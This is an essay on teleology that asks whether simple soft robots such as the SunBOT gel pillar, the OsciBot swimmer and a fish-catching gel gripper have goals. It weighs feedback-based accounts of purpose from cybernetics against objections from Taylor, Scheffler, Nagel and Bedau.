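# Do Simple Robots Have Goals? Design, Feedback and the Language of Purpose

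## The gel machines and the words needed to discuss them

Teleology is the study of purpose: what a heart is for, why a bird builds a nest, whether a machine can pursue anything. Simple robots are a test case because people say that a robot seeks a light or avoids a wall even when it plainly has no mind. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a sentence true. Some hold that a goal consists in the way behaviour corrects itself. Others look to the description that best predicts the behaviour, or to the maker's intentions, and still others ask whether the outcome matters to the machine itself.

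The test works best on machines whose workings engineers can describe more or less fully. Several come from soft robotics, the branch of engineering that builds robots from soft materials such as rubber and gel. A hydrogel is a mesh of polymer chains swollen with water. A piece of gel changes shape as it absorbs or expels water, so a single material can sense, convert energy and move, as the review *Light-Responsive Hydrogels for Soft Robotics* explains. A conventional robot divides those jobs among a sensor, a battery, a motor and a processor.

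### A pillar that bends to face a lamp

SunBOT, short for "sunflower-like biomimetic omnidirectional tracker", is a gel pillar about a millimetre thick and one to two centimetres tall that stands in water. Qian, Zhao and Alsaid (2019), in *Artificial phototropism for omnidirectional tracking and harvesting of light*, describe how their team at the University of California, Los Angeles, made it. The gel holds water below about 32 °C and expels it above that temperature. Gold nanoparticles, spread evenly through the gel, absorb light and turn it into heat.

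The team names four steps in the pillar's movement: detection, actuation, aiming and recovery. We can describe all four using only heat, water and shade. When a laser beam one millimetre wide strikes the pillar, the gold particles heat the lit side past 32 °C, while the far side stays cooler. The lit side expels water and shrinks, which bends the pillar towards the lamp. Eventually the tip shades the heated spot, which cools, takes up water again and swells. This unbends the pillar slightly and lets the light back in. The two changes soon balance, and the pillar rests with its tip pointing at the lamp. If the experimenters move the lamp, the pillar bends towards its new position, and if they switch it off, the pillar straightens.

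Temperature measurements support this explanation. As the pillar lines up with the light, both sides settle close to 32 °C, the lit side just above and the shaded side just below. The team's comparison curves for a pillar without self-shading do not converge in this way. The bending therefore stops because of the shade rather than because the gel can bend no further.

Qian and colleagues report a tracking accuracy above 99.8%, which they define as the pillar's final bending angle divided by the angle of the light. This measures where the pillar ends up but not the path it takes. The fastest version reached 90 degrees within 3.5 seconds. It had pores about 50 micrometres wide, which let water escape quickly. Pores of 5 to 10 micrometres made the pillar much slower, and the published snapshots of its movement run to 40 seconds. The pillar does not line up with the light if the lamp's power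 is below a minimum, which varies with the angle.

SunBOT's pillar is the same all the way round and has no built-in hinge, so it can bend toward light from any side. Many other light-sensitive materials bend along a line fixed by their internal structure, wherever the light is. Biologists draw the same distinction in plants between nastic movements, whose direction depends on the plant's anatomy, and tropistic ones, whose direction depends on the stimulus.

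### Feedback, error and reference value

Engineers call SunBOT's arrangement negative feedback, meaning that a departure from some value produces a change that reduces the departure. In Cambridge University Press' *Smart material tracks light like a sunflower*, Mingming Ma, a chemist who was not involved in the work, identified this feedback loop as the work's major advance.

In another material, adding a piece of foil created such a loop, and changing the foil's starting position reversed it. Yang, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Regulated Opto-Mechanical Soft Robotic Actuators*, worked with a strip of liquid crystal elastomer, a rubbery polymer that bends when light warms it. On its own, the strip bent in proportion to the brightness of the lamp. The team then fitted a small screen of aluminium foil. When the screen started above the beam, bending lowered it into the light and shaded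 the strip, so the angle levelled off however bright the lamp became. When the screen started in the beam, bending moved it aside and let in more light, creating positive feedback that bent the strip still further.

A loop that reduces departures needs a value for them to depart from. Yang and colleagues write of a "set point or desired state". The term reference value is more neutral, since it does not suggest that a strip of rubber desires anything. In a thermostat the reference value is the temperature on the dial, and the error is the difference between that temperature and the temperature of the room. For SunBOT, let θ be the lamp's angle from the vertical and φ the angle to which the pillar has bent. The error is then

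e = θ − φ,

and with the lamp at 90 degrees an accuracy above 99.8% leaves an error of less than 0.2 degrees.

The gel responds to heat, and no part of the pillar stores θ or measures φ. The temperature around which the pillar's two sides settle is a property of the polymer, and chemists can shift it. Another version of SunBOT, made from a modified polymer, tracks light in water at 70 °C. The pillar's reference value could therefore be either the direction of the lamp or the temperature at which the gel sheds its water. An engineer can accurately describe the same movement as correcting a pointing error or as regulating a temperature. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow inferred goals from feedback loops in a 1943 paper that helped to found cybernetics. Anyone who does the same with the pillar will have to choose between these two descriptions or accept both.

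### When the correction overshoots

The same laboratory made a second machine from nearly the same gel. In *Soft phototactic swimmer based on self-sustained hydrogel oscillator*, Zhao, Xuan and colleagues (2019) varied the amount of cross-linker, which ties the polymer chains together. Pillars with 2% or 3% cross-linker by weight bent towards the laser and stayed there, much as SunBOT does. Pillars with 1.5% swung past the beam and back, and kept swinging even though the light was constant.

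The looser gel has larger pores, so water moves through it faster, and it shrinks more for the same amount of light. Water takes roughly t²/D to diffuse through a layer of depth t, where D measures how easily water moves through the gel. A looser pillar has a higher D, and a thinner layer of it has to shrink to produce a given bend; both shorten the time. The pillar therefore bends fast enough to swing past the lamp's direction. Its tip then shades the heated spot completely, the spot cools below 32 °C, and the pillar springs back until light strikes the spot again. In a later physical model, *Photodriven Self-Excited Hydrogel Oscillators*, Xuan, Zhou and colleagues (2022) attribute the swinging to light falling alternately on the pillar's upper and lower surfaces, so that a steady lamp produces a bending force that comes and goes. One pillar swung for an hour with hardly any change in rhythm.

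The gel's recipe alone does not determine whether a pillar tracks the light steadily or oscillates. Even the 1.5% gel tracks steadily if the laser is weak, and at one setting (a pillar 0.9 millimetres thick, a laser of 500 milliwatts) it tracked when it had to bend 56 degrees or less and oscillated from 59 degrees upwards. Resting in line with the lamp and swinging about that line are thus two regimes of one feedback loop. By Zhao's account in Lifeboat Foundation's *A soft phototactic swimming robot built using a self-sustained hydrogel oscillator*, the swinging was not planned; he noticed it and then wondered how it could happen.

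Zhao and colleagues used the swinging to propel a robot, OsciBot. It is a flat sheet of gel that floats on water, with a long gel strip at right angles to it. Light on the strip makes it beat like a flipper, which drives the robot away from the lamp. The highest speed reported in the paper's results is 1.15 body lengths, or 18.3 millimetres, a minute, although the introduction gives the speed as more than 1.15 body lengths a minute. When the experimenters switched the light off, the robot soon stopped.

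It is hard to say simply what OsciBot is directed at, because its strip bends towards the light while the robot as a whole moves away from it. The feedback loop acts on the strip's bending and has no set distance from the lamp to reach or keep, though a person watching from above may well say that OsciBot flees the light.

Later gel machines do more. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulated underwater phototaxis of a photoresponsive hydrogel-based phototactic vehicle*, report a free-swimming gel that follows a light instead of moving away from it and gets through obstacles, with no electronics and in light about as strong as sunlight. Cezana, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) also work on this kind of movement in *Autonomous phototaxis of hydrogel swimmers*. In *Autonomous hydrogel locomotion regulated by light and electric fields*, Yang, Li and colleagues describe the most versatile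 of these gels, which they designed to pick up cargo, deliver it, avoid obstacles and return. A constant electric field drives the gels and light reverses their electric charge, without anyone directing the separate steps.

In *SunLightBots*, Lee, Torres Crespo and colleagues (2026) present similar robots that use an elastomer instead of gel. They weigh less than a gram and swim, crawl and jump in light close to ordinary full sunlight. Light heats a strip until it contracts and snaps a curved beam downwards, which closes small shutters over the strip. The strip then cools, the beam snaps back and the shutters open. Like SunBOT, these robots shade themselves and have no sensor or controller. But their cycle controls when the beam snaps and does not turn the robot towards anything. Self-shading keeps the jumping robot jumping, but it is much harder to name an outcome that the loop secures there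 than in SunBOT, which self-shading brings into line with a lamp.

### A gripper that closes on a fish

The most lifelike of the gel robots may be the one with the simplest internal workings. *Hydraulic hydrogel actuators and robots optically and sonically camouflaged in water* (Yuk, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes a transparent gripper, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose six gel fingers caught, lifted and released a live goldfish without harming it. Each finger is hollow. Water under pressure inflates it and makes it curl, and it straightens when the water leaves. One of the team's pumped actuators curled into a full circle within a second, while a similar piece of the same gel took 20 hours to swell into half a circle by absorbing water on its own.

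Syringe pumps outside the tank, running code that the researchers wrote, move all six fingers with a single water supply. The methods section mentions no sensor for the fish. According to MIT News' *Transparent, gel-based robots can catch and release live fish*, the researchers pumped water in and out to close and open the hand, and it closed around the goldfish as the fish swam past. Neither account states whether someone started the pumps on seeing the fish or a timed program happened to run at the right moment. Either way, the decision to close the hand was made outside the gel. If the fish had darted off after the pumps started, the fingers would still have closed unless a person intervened.

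Whether a robot corrects itself can therefore depend on what counts as part of the robot. The gripper and its pumps, as the paper describes them, get no feedback from the fish. If a researcher watched the tank and chose when to act, then the gripper, pumps and researcher together did get that feedback, through the researcher's eyes. SunBOT has feedback without a researcher, because its loop includes only the pillar and the light that falls on it.

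A function is what a thing or a part is for. The gripper has a function, and so do its parts: the fingers are for gripping and the tubes are for carrying water. Similarly, a clock is for telling the time, although it pursues nothing. SunBOT's parts also have functions; its gold particles, for example, are for turning light into heat. Saying that a thing has a function does not imply that it has a goal, meaning an outcome towards which its own behaviour is directed. The dispute is about what it takes for behaviour to be directed in this way.

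A designer's purpose is the outcome the maker wanted when building the machine, and it need not match anything the machine does in a given trial. Qian and colleagues wanted to recover solar energy. A flat surface that receives power P<sub>max</sub> from light falling straight onto it receives only P<sub>max</sub> cos θ when the light arrives at an angle θ, which at 60 degrees is half. An array of small SunBOTs, which they used to evaporate water, kept about 90% of its full output at that angle. But a single pillar bends just as readily to a green laser on a laboratory bench, where it harvests no sunlight. Yuk and colleagues at MIT wanted fast, strong and nearly invisible actuators. They used the fingers to catch the goldfish as a demonstration, but had not developed the technology for catching fish.

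### Three questions about one machine

The sentence "the pillar bends so that it faces the lamp" can answer three different questions, and much confusion about simple robots comes from mixing them up.

The words "so that" are misleading in an explanation of how the machine works, because the pillar faces the lamp only after it has bent, and a later state cannot cause an earlier one. The correct explanation involves gold, heat, water and shade. It is precise enough that a numerical model Qian and colleagues built from these processes reproduces the bending and temperatures they measured.

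Another question is why the machine was built this way, and the answer depends on what its builders wanted. The team wanted a surface that would keep facing the sun, so it chose a gel that shrinks on the lit side. A different team could build an identical pillar for another purpose, such as a signal receiver or a classroom toy.

The remaining question is whether the machine has a goal, that is, whether the pillar's behaviour is directed towards facing the lamp in some sense that is true of the pillar itself. The other two answers bear on this question, but neither settles it without a further premise. Someone who argues that there is no goal because the mechanism explains everything has to account for animals, whose movements also have mechanisms. Someone who finds the goal in the mechanism has to explain why SunBOT's loop gives it a goal and OsciBot's does not, or else accept that both have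 goals and say what OsciBot's is. If the designer's purpose supplies the goal, then the gripper has a goal as much as the pillar does, although nothing in its gel responds to the fish.

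## A goal as what a feedback loop corrects towards

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts that the project did not succeed but led Wiener to connect purpose with negative feedback. In 1943 he and Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The paper argued that some machines are purposeful in their own right, and that the same analysis of purpose fits machines and animals. If they were right, someone who watched how SunBOT corrects itself could find the pillar's goal without asking what its makers wanted.

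### How the 1943 paper sorts behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe an object by what affects it and what changes it produces around it, leaving aside its inner structure. They define behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings. Since that covers nearly everything, they divide behaviour into kinds.

They call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Behaviour is passive if the energy comes straight from outside, as when someone throws a stone, or stays outside, as when a bird soars on the wind. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation", in time or space, with some other object or event. On this definition a goal is a relation between two things, and nobody needs to have it in mind.

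"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls purposeful behaviour teleological only if it uses feedback while it is going on. Teleological behaviour may also involve prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever it reacts to. SunBOT is like the amoeba in this respect, because it bends towards the lamp's present position.

People make clocks, guns and torpedoes for a purpose, but of these only a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism counts as "intrinsically purposeful". A clock's hands move in an orderly way, but not towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can also be fired at random, and its working doesn't depend on hitting anything. The torpedo receives signals from the ship as it runs, so it turns when the ship turns. The paper also gives the example of a roulette wheel, which its makers design to stop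 at random. A designer's purpose is therefore not enough to make a machine purposeful in this sense.

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces precedents for the idea in American psychology and philosophy. In 1915 Edwin Holt imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side that drives a fin on the other. With one spot and one fin, it only turns in circles. With a second pair arranged the other way round, it swims towards the light. Holt thought its movement refers to something outside it only when it has both pairs. SunBOT gets the same result without separate spots or fins, because every side of its pillar can both absorb light and shrink.

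The goldfish gripper is harder to classify. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet they also allow purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. Nahas reconciles the two statements by distinguishing between behaviour only triggered by a signal from the goal and behaviour guided by such signals throughout. If a researcher saw the fish and started the pumps, the researcher and gripper together acted like the striking snake. If a timed program closed the fingers, no signal from the fish was involved, and the gripper was more like the gun.

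SunBOT looks like a clear case of the same kind as the torpedo, and it fits a forecast that Rosenblueth and colleagues made in their 1943 paper. An engineer at that time who wanted a robot that behaved like an animal would have built it from metal parts and vacuum tubes. But they thought that later engineers, knowing more about proteins and other colloids, might try to give a robot a mammal's structure as well as its behaviour. Colloids, which include gels, are materials in which one substance is finely dispersed in another. SunBOT's pillar is nothing like a mammal, but it is a robot made from a colloid and it has a feedback loop.

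Their own classification nevertheless seems to exclude it. The pillar has no battery or fuel, and the energy for its bending comes from the lamp while the lamp is shining, so its behaviour is passive. In the 1943 scheme, only active behaviour can be purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped this restriction in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, written in 1950. Nahas reports that they now accepted passive purposeful behaviour, with the compass as an example. The source of energy does seem irrelevant to purpose, since a torpedo powered through a cable would chase a ship just as well. But a compass needle swings back to north much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, and it is far from obvious that either pursues anything.

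### A loop with numbers

A little arithmetic shows what correcting towards a value amounts to. The following loop is an illustration and not a model of the gel. A pointer turns in steps, and at each step it turns by some multiple g of the angle that still separates it from its target:

next angle = angle + g × (target − angle).

Let the target be 60° and the starting angle 0°.

| g | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | What happens |
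|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0° | 30° | 45° | 52.5° | closes in on 60° |
| 1.5 | 0° | 90° | 45° | 67.5° | overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 0° | 120° | 0° | 120° | swings for ever |
| 2.2 | 0° | 132° | −26.4° | 163.7° | swings ever wider and misses |

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − g, where g is the loop's gain. If g is 0.5, the error halves at each step. If g is 2.2, the error changes sign and grows by a fifth, so each correction leaves the system further from its target.

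Rosenblueth and colleagues illustrate this failure with an imagined machine that steers by the light of a moving target. If it turns too far, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots again, and swings more and more widely until it misses the target. They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. According to Wiener, whom Nahas quotes, the engineering came first. Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot in this way, and Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor.

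William T. Powers applied control theory to human behaviour and analysed a more general loop. His *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) showed that one step size takes the system to its resting value in a single jump, and that exactly twice that size makes it oscillate without end. For the pointer, these sizes are g = 1 and g = 2. Powers also pointed out that strong feedback will seem bound to become unstable if we treat it as a chain of instantaneous responses. A real system can stay steady because its output takes time to change and has gone only part of the way when the next correction begins. In the gel pillars, water causes this delay. The comparison ends there, because the looser pillars keep swinging by a steady width over a range of settings, while the pointer does so only when g is exactly 2.

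The arithmetic also shows how a movement can be directed at a later state without that state causing it. The rule uses only the target value and the pointer's present angle. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, argues that present causes have present effects, but in a circle, so that the angle and the turn affect each other.

When g is 2.2, the pointer never reaches 60°, so it has no final condition. Yet every turn is towards 60°, and an observer who guessed the form of the rule could work out the target. The first two turns are 132° and −158.4°, whose ratio is −1.2. That gives a g of 2.2, and 132 divided by 2.2 is 60. Rosenblueth and colleagues evidently think that a goal survives failure, because they write of the machine missing its goal and of the patient's purpose going unfulfilled. They put the idea better near the end of the paper, where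 they describe teleological behaviour as controlled by the difference between the object's present state and the state interpreted as its purpose. On that wording, a swinging pillar can have the same goal as a steady one.

### Taylor's objections and the reply

The main argument about the paper appeared in the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science, which printed a criticism by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor.

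Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the definitions far too loose. If behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. He noted that the paper he was criticising uses the word "correlation" only once and does not define it, and that in ordinary speech two things are correlated if they are related to each other in any way. Almost any process leaves its object related to something in this sense.

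Two of his examples, which Nahas reports, are a roulette wheel that someone weights so that it tends to stop in one position, and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January. Each now reaches a final condition in a definite relation to another object or event, so by the 1943 definition each has become purposeful.

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was little in their paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object", but they held to the main idea. Their best example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls steered the car. For them, purpose had to be "recognizable from the nature of the act" (quoted by Nahas), not from studying the inside of the thing that acts.

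The car example is a good reply to the clock example, because the car turns after the man if he dodges. If someone had kept the clock going past midnight, nothing in it would have brought it back to stopping at the new year. It stopped then by coincidence and not through feedback, so a definition that requires feedback excludes it. The weighted wheel is a harder case, since it does turn back when someone pushes its heavy side up. Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted it, along with the compass, as a case of passive purpose.

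Taylor's deeper suspicion was that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The car example does not remove this doubt, because readers recognise the car's goal at once from knowing what a driver who chased a pedestrian would want. In the same way, anyone who knows about solar panels will see the pillar as trying to face the lamp. To answer Taylor, a defender of the feedback account needs a way to identify the goal that does not depend on what people would want in the machine's place.

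### Does the pillar regulate its angle or its temperature?

SunBOT's feedback loop, for example, could be correcting either the direction the pillar points or the temperature of the pillar's lit side, which settles at about 32 °C.

The pillar stores no setting for either, but it may still have a reference value. *The Engineering of Purpose* gives the example of a flush toilet, in which a float rises with the water and closes the inlet valve. The float's position on the link that joins it to the valve determines the level at which the water stops, although no part of the tank represents that level as a number. Powers defines the reference value as the value that the controlled quantity has when nothing is disturbing it. His definition covers such cases because it makes no assumption about what inside the system keeps the quantity at that value.

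He also devised a test to find out which quantity a system controls. An experimenter disturbs a quantity and works out how much it would change if the system did nothing to oppose the disturbance. If it changes much less than that because the system's action cancels the disturbance, it may be the controlled quantity. The experimenter must then check that the system cannot control the quantity without sensing it.

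In one of Powers's experiments, a person watched four bars on a screen, each drifting up and down under its own random disturbance. A single handle moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other. The person picked one bar and held it as steady as possible. Because the handle affected every bar, its movements alone did not reveal the choice. But when Powers compared how much each bar moved with how much it would have moved if the handle and disturbances had been unrelated, the chosen bar stood out clearly. When he covered that bar with cardboard, the person lost control of it, while covering the others made no difference.

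Neither Powers nor SunBOT's makers report trying this test on the pillar. The outcomes below are predictions from the known mechanism, and nobody has yet measured them.

Moving the lamp will not show whether the pillar is correcting its pointing error or the temperature of its lit side. If the pillar stayed still, the error would grow and the temperature would change, and bending to follow the lamp corrects both. To tell which, we need a disturbance that changes the temperature without changing the direction of the light.

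| What the experimenter does | If the pillar could not move | What the mechanism implies | What the movement restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the lamp | pointing error and temperature both change | the pillar bends to face the lamp again | both |
| Warms the lit side slightly with a fine wire | temperature rises, pointing error stays the same | the pillar bends slightly further and shades itself more | temperature only |
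| Cools the lit side slightly with a jet of water | temperature falls, pointing error stays the same | the pillar unbends slightly and lets in more light | temperature only |

In the last two cases the pillar moves its tip away from where it was pointing, which brings the temperature back towards its old value. The tip's angle might change by only a fraction of a degree, because a small movement makes a large difference to the shade, so the experimenter would have to measure it precisely. But the direction of the change matters more than its size. A system that was holding its angle to the lamp would not move if the lamp had not moved.

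Checking what the gel senses leads to the same conclusion. If the jet is cold enough, the pillar will straighten even though the light falls on it exactly as before. The gel responds to heat, and the lamp's direction affects it only through the heat it causes.

Gluing a small opaque flag beside the tip, so that its shadow reached the heated spot early, would have a larger effect. The pillar should then stop well short of the lamp, with its lit side still close to 32 °C. The wire and the jet are still better tests, because they don't change how the pillar is built. Someone who thinks the pillar controls its angle could fairly reply that the flag has changed the setting, as moving the float does in a toilet tank, and that the pillar will now follow the lamp at a constant offset. They could add that the version of SunBOT made for hot water has a different temperature setting and still faces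 the lamp.

On Powers's test, then, the pillar regulates its temperature, but only while a bright enough lamp is shining, because it has no heat source of its own. When someone switches off the lamp, the lit side cools to the temperature of the water and the pillar can't warm it, whereas a thermostat in a cold house can turn on the boiler.

The pillar regulates temperature, yet it points with an accuracy above 99.8%. Powers explains results of this kind with the example of a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head and which turns to follow a passing insect. The bird's head keeps pace almost perfectly, though the bird only has to keep the insect's image still on its retina. The exact match between head and insect comes from the geometry of light, and would remain even if the bird's nerves and muscles were somewhat irregular, provided that its corrections were strong enough. Similarly, because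 light travels in straight lines, the pillar's tip shades the heated spot best when the pillar is in line with the beam, and the gel needs no fine calibration to stop there.

Powers says that control systems control what they sense. A designer who wants to control something in the outside world must therefore make what the machine senses depend on that thing and on as little else as possible. In SunBOT, the shape of the pillar makes the temperature of the gel depend on the direction of the lamp. By holding that temperature steady, the loop keeps the pillar pointed at the lamp, as SunBOT's makers wanted.

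This result is awkward for the 1943 account, which defined a goal as a relation to another object and said that feedback guides an object towards that goal. In the pillar, feedback most directly maintains a condition of the gel itself. Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that the temperature of a spot in the gel belongs to the inner workings, which their method leaves aside, and that an outside observer can see the pillar turn to the lamp whatever direction the light comes from. But the tip's movement is also outward behaviour, and a warm wire would make the pillar move its tip even if the lamp stayed still.

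The problem also arises for a torpedo that homes on the sound of a ship. The torpedo corrects a difference between the signals at its microphones, and a decoy that makes the same sound will attract it just as well. If a goal is strictly whatever the loop corrects towards, then the torpedo's goal is an equal signal at both microphones, and the pillar's goal is a lit side at about 32 °C. To say that their goals are the ship and the lamp, we need a reason beyond the loop itself.

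### Missing targets and too many targets

A relation needs two things, and sometimes one of them does not exist. Nahas recounts that the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already raised the case of someone hunting for a pin, where the hunt may go on in the usual way even though there is no pin to find. Israel Scheffler made this an explicit objection to feedback accounts in his 1959 article "Thoughts on Teleology". A torpedo launched into an empty sea receives no signals from a ship and has no distance to close, yet it seems natural to say that it is searching for a ship.

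Perry's answer was that the pin is hypothetical. If it existed, finding it would complete the hunter's behaviour as a key fits a lock. A defender of the 1943 paper can likewise say that the torpedo would turn towards a ship if one came within range. But as Nahas points out, the goal is then no longer out in the environment where anyone can see it. The observer has to infer it from a tendency inside the hunter or the machine, and Rosenblueth and Wiener had wanted to avoid that kind of inference.

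Powers's approach deals with the missing target more simply. A reference value is a value of something the system senses, and it can exist when nothing in the world matches it. A thermostat set to 20 °C has that reference value even if no room in the house is near 20 °C. This is one advantage of placing the pillar's goal in its temperature. A drawback is that, when applied to people, the approach seems to turn a search for a lost pin into a search for the sight or feel of one, although most people searching for a pin want the pin itself.

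The objection has less force against SunBOT than against the torpedo, because in the dark the pillar stands straight and does not search. It would bend if someone switched on a lamp, but until then it shows no behaviour whose goal needs explaining.

Scheffler's other objection is that behaviour fits too many goals. When the pillar comes to rest facing a lamp, it is also pointing away from the opposite wall, shading its own base and leaning over a certain patch of the tank's floor. Each of these is a final condition in a definite relation to some object, so we need a further reason to count only facing the lamp as the goal.

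The observer's interests can't settle which outcome is the goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau argues against using human interest to decide which systems have goals at all, and his reasons apply here too. If human interest determined goals, they would depend on the existence of people. Yet there are surely undiscovered forms of life whose goals interest nobody, and caring about an outcome does not make a system pursue it.

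Powers's test works better because it separates outcomes that happen to go together. In the experiment with the four bars, a person could have held at least sixteen things steady, such as the position of one bar, the difference in height between two, or three bars in a straight line. With one handle the person could control only one of them at a time, and disturbing the bars independently showed which one. The same method rules out most of the pillar's supposed goals. If we move the wall of the tank, the pillar stays where it is. If we use a mirror to bring the beam in from a new side, the pillar should bend towards the mirror, so even the lamp matters only as the source of the light.

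Some candidate goals remain hard to tell apart. Near 32 °C the gel's temperature and water content change together, and it would be hard to disturb one without the other. An experimenter might never find out which of the two the pillar regulates, and there may be no further fact to find. But this uncertainty is much smaller than Scheffler's objection suggests, and choosing between heat and water doesn't require appealing to a human purpose.

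Bedau raises a problem that no such test can solve. A defective system may return reliably to the wrong state, and if correction alone determines a system's goal, that wrong state is its goal. A pillar with a crooked tip, for example, might always settle ten degrees to one side of the lamp and return there when pushed. Its makers would call it a faulty sun-tracker, but its loop corrects towards that position as firmly as a good pillar's loop corrects towards the lamp, and it keeps its lit side at 32 °C just as well. To say that the pillar has gone wrong, its makers have to compare it with what they wanted or with what other pillars do, because nothing in its own feedback makes ten degrees off a mistake.

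## The difference between seeking a goal and coming to rest

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and if someone pushes it up the side, it rolls back. It therefore shows plasticity and persistence, the two signs by which philosophers hoped to recognise goals from behaviour alone. Plasticity means reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence means returning to a course towards an outcome after a disturbance. Yet hardly anyone thinks the marble is trying to reach the bottom. Bedau's "equilibrium problem" is to find a condition that excludes marbles, pendulums and everything else that merely settles into a balance, while keeping the systems that do have goals.

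SunBOT also settles into a balance between the heat of the lamp and the shade of its own tip. A sceptic can say that the pillar comes to rest facing the lamp just as the marble comes to rest at the bottom of the bowl, and that neither has a goal. Anyone who thinks only the pillar has a goal has to point to a difference between them.

### One equation for the marble and the loop

The difference need not show in the way the two approach their end states. Suppose that someone fills the bowl with honey, so that the marble creeps down instead of rolling past the bottom. Let x be its distance from the lowest point. Near the bottom the slope is about x/R, where R is the radius of the bowl's curve, so gravity pulls the marble back with a force of about Wx/R, W being the marble's weight in honey. The honey resists with a force of c times the marble's speed. In thick honey these forces balance almost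 at once, which gives

rate of change of x = −kx, with k = W/(cR).

Now take a room with a machine that heats or cools it in proportion to the difference between the room's temperature and the setting on a dial. If x is that difference, and little heat leaks through the walls, then once again

rate of change of x = −kx,

where k now depends on the strength of the machine's response and on how much heat it takes to warm the room. In both cases x shrinks by the same fraction in every equal stretch of time. If k is 0.7 per second, a marble four centimetres from the bottom is two centimetres away after about a second and one centimetre away after two. The pointer in the previous section did the same in jumps when its gain was 0.5.

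Nobody could tell from a record of x alone whether it came from a bowl of honey or a control system. A cup of tea cooling to room temperature follows much the same equation without regulating anything.

In a thinner liquid the marble overshoots and rocks back and forth, as a feedback loop does when its corrections come late. But a marble in a still bowl never climbs higher than the point where someone released it, because it has only the energy it gained from being lifted. The pointer with a gain of 2.2 swung wider at every turn, and a real machine can do that only by drawing on a supply of energy. The looser gel pillars likewise keep swinging under a steady lamp, whereas an ordinary pendulum under water soon stops.

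### Counting the routes

Perhaps a system with a goal can reach it in many more circumstances than a marble can. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed something like this in 1953. According to Tugby's *Teleology*, he considered a system's "variancy", the range of surrounding conditions in which it can reach a given end. A system counts as plastic if there is more than one such set of conditions.

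Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, gave a more formal account in 1961. He considered a system with parts whose states affect whether it is in an end state, G. A primary variation is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is "directively organized" towards G if the other parts respond to such changes in a way that keeps it in G or brings it back. One of Nagel's examples was the system that keeps the concentration of water in a mammal's blood at about 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it. For Nagel, the more variations a system can compensate for, the more directively organized it is.

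Goal-directedness then comes in degrees, and Tugby wonders why we shouldn't accept that the marble has some, though less than a homing missile. The marble returns to the bottom only if it stays inside the bowl, while the missile follows its target through all sorts of turns. Nagel himself worried that the term would no longer distinguish anything if it covered nearly every process, but this worry is not decisive. Temperature is a useful concept even though everything has one, because some things are hotter than others.

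But routes, unlike temperatures, have no obvious common scale. A marble in a bowl a kilometre wide would return to the bottom from a far greater range of positions than SunBOT can reach in its tank, while SunBOT can follow a lamp on any side if the lamp is bright enough. It is hard to see how to compare metres of bowl with degrees of lamp angle, and unless we can, the claim that SunBOT is more goal-directed than the marble has no clear meaning.

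We could ask instead whether the system finds another way when something blocks the usual one. The marble may stop against a ridge glued across its path. A thermostat can make up for a blocked radiator by running the others for longer. But a rod that stopped SunBOT's pillar halfway would probably hold it there, since the pillar can do little except keep pressing towards the light. By this test SunBOT is closer to the marble than to the thermostat, although Hou and colleagues' free-swimming gel does get through obstacles.

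### Parts that could vary independently

Nagel preferred to exclude the marble altogether. He took from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) the requirement that a system's variables be independent, or "orthogonal". Within limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble fails this requirement because, under the laws of motion, its position in the bowl determines the force that pulls it back.

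Nagel's contrasting example was the Watt governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, and as it speeds up they swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, since no law of nature connects the two. Similarly, if someone disconnects a thermostat's wire, the boiler can be on or off at any room temperature.

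Whether SunBOT passes the test depends on which variables we choose. The temperature of its lit side and how much that side shrinks are linked by the physics of the polymer, much as the marble's position is linked to the force on it. But the pillar's angle affects the light on the heated spot only because the tip casts a shadow there, and a pillar that did not shade itself would lack that link.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls the requirement "somewhat obscure", and Bedau asks exactly which variables have to be independent. He rejects several answers by imagining pendulums that satisfy them but surely have no goals. If any two variables that govern the motion will do, a pendulum qualifies when its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature. If two independent forces must restore the end state, a pendulum qualifies when it has a steel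 bob and a magnet underneath, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back.

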